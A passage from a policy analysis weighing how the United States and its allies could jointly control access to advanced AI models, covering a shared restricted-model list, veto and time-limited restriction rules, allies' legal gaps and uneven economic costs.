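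The reasoning is that each side needs the other, because allied companies supply much of what American models run on. The German Marshall Fund considers the existing export-control groups unsuitable because they have too many members, decide by consensus and update their lists slowly. It reports that at Evian the heads of the leading American developers called for a US-led coalition that would combine access to advanced models with chip controls that exclude adversaries.

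In a full version, allies would share a list of restricted models and a duty to guard them. If France approved its cybersecurity agency as a user, French officials would check the agency's security, and French courts would punish anyone who passed its access to others. Washington would then have less reason to treat France as a possible route to China.

The two sides would have to agree on who can add a model to the list. Under the old COCOM rules any member could block an addition, but Washington is unlikely to let a foreign government veto restrictions on an American company's model. If allies had only a right to comment, they would have to guard models without gaining much protection. One compromise would let the United States restrict a model on its own for two weeks. The restriction would then lapse for members unless most of them agreed to extend it.

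Under that compromise, the June restrictions would have ended for allies on 26 June unless their governments had found the Amazon report convincing. South Korea could also have investigated the telecoms company that worried American officials, instead of losing access along with everyone else. But the United States kept its own licensing rules throughout the COCOM years, and an administration could again add national restrictions on top of the common list.

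Many allies would need new laws to do their share. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* finds that they often lack equivalents of the American powers over foreign-made goods and blacklisted companies. Most can introduce some controls on chips, but according to the study, their willingness and capacity to enforce those controls matter as much as their legal authority. Most allies, like the United States, still have no law that covers remote use of a model.

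The burden would also be uneven. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that an allied regime for AI chips will last only if the United States offsets the different costs its controls impose on allied economies. The same is probably true of models. A country with large sales to China would risk retaliation by joining, while one with little Chinese trade would get the same access at almost no risk.

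The Five Eyes ministers took a small step towards a common list in August, when they discussed which characteristics of a model might call for extra government scrutiny, but they announced no agreed criteria. The German Marshall Fund's working group could take this further, but it would need to act fast. By Rasser's account, American officials went from the Amazon findings to the letter in about 24 hours. A group that met every few months would have met too late to discuss the June restrictions while they were in force.
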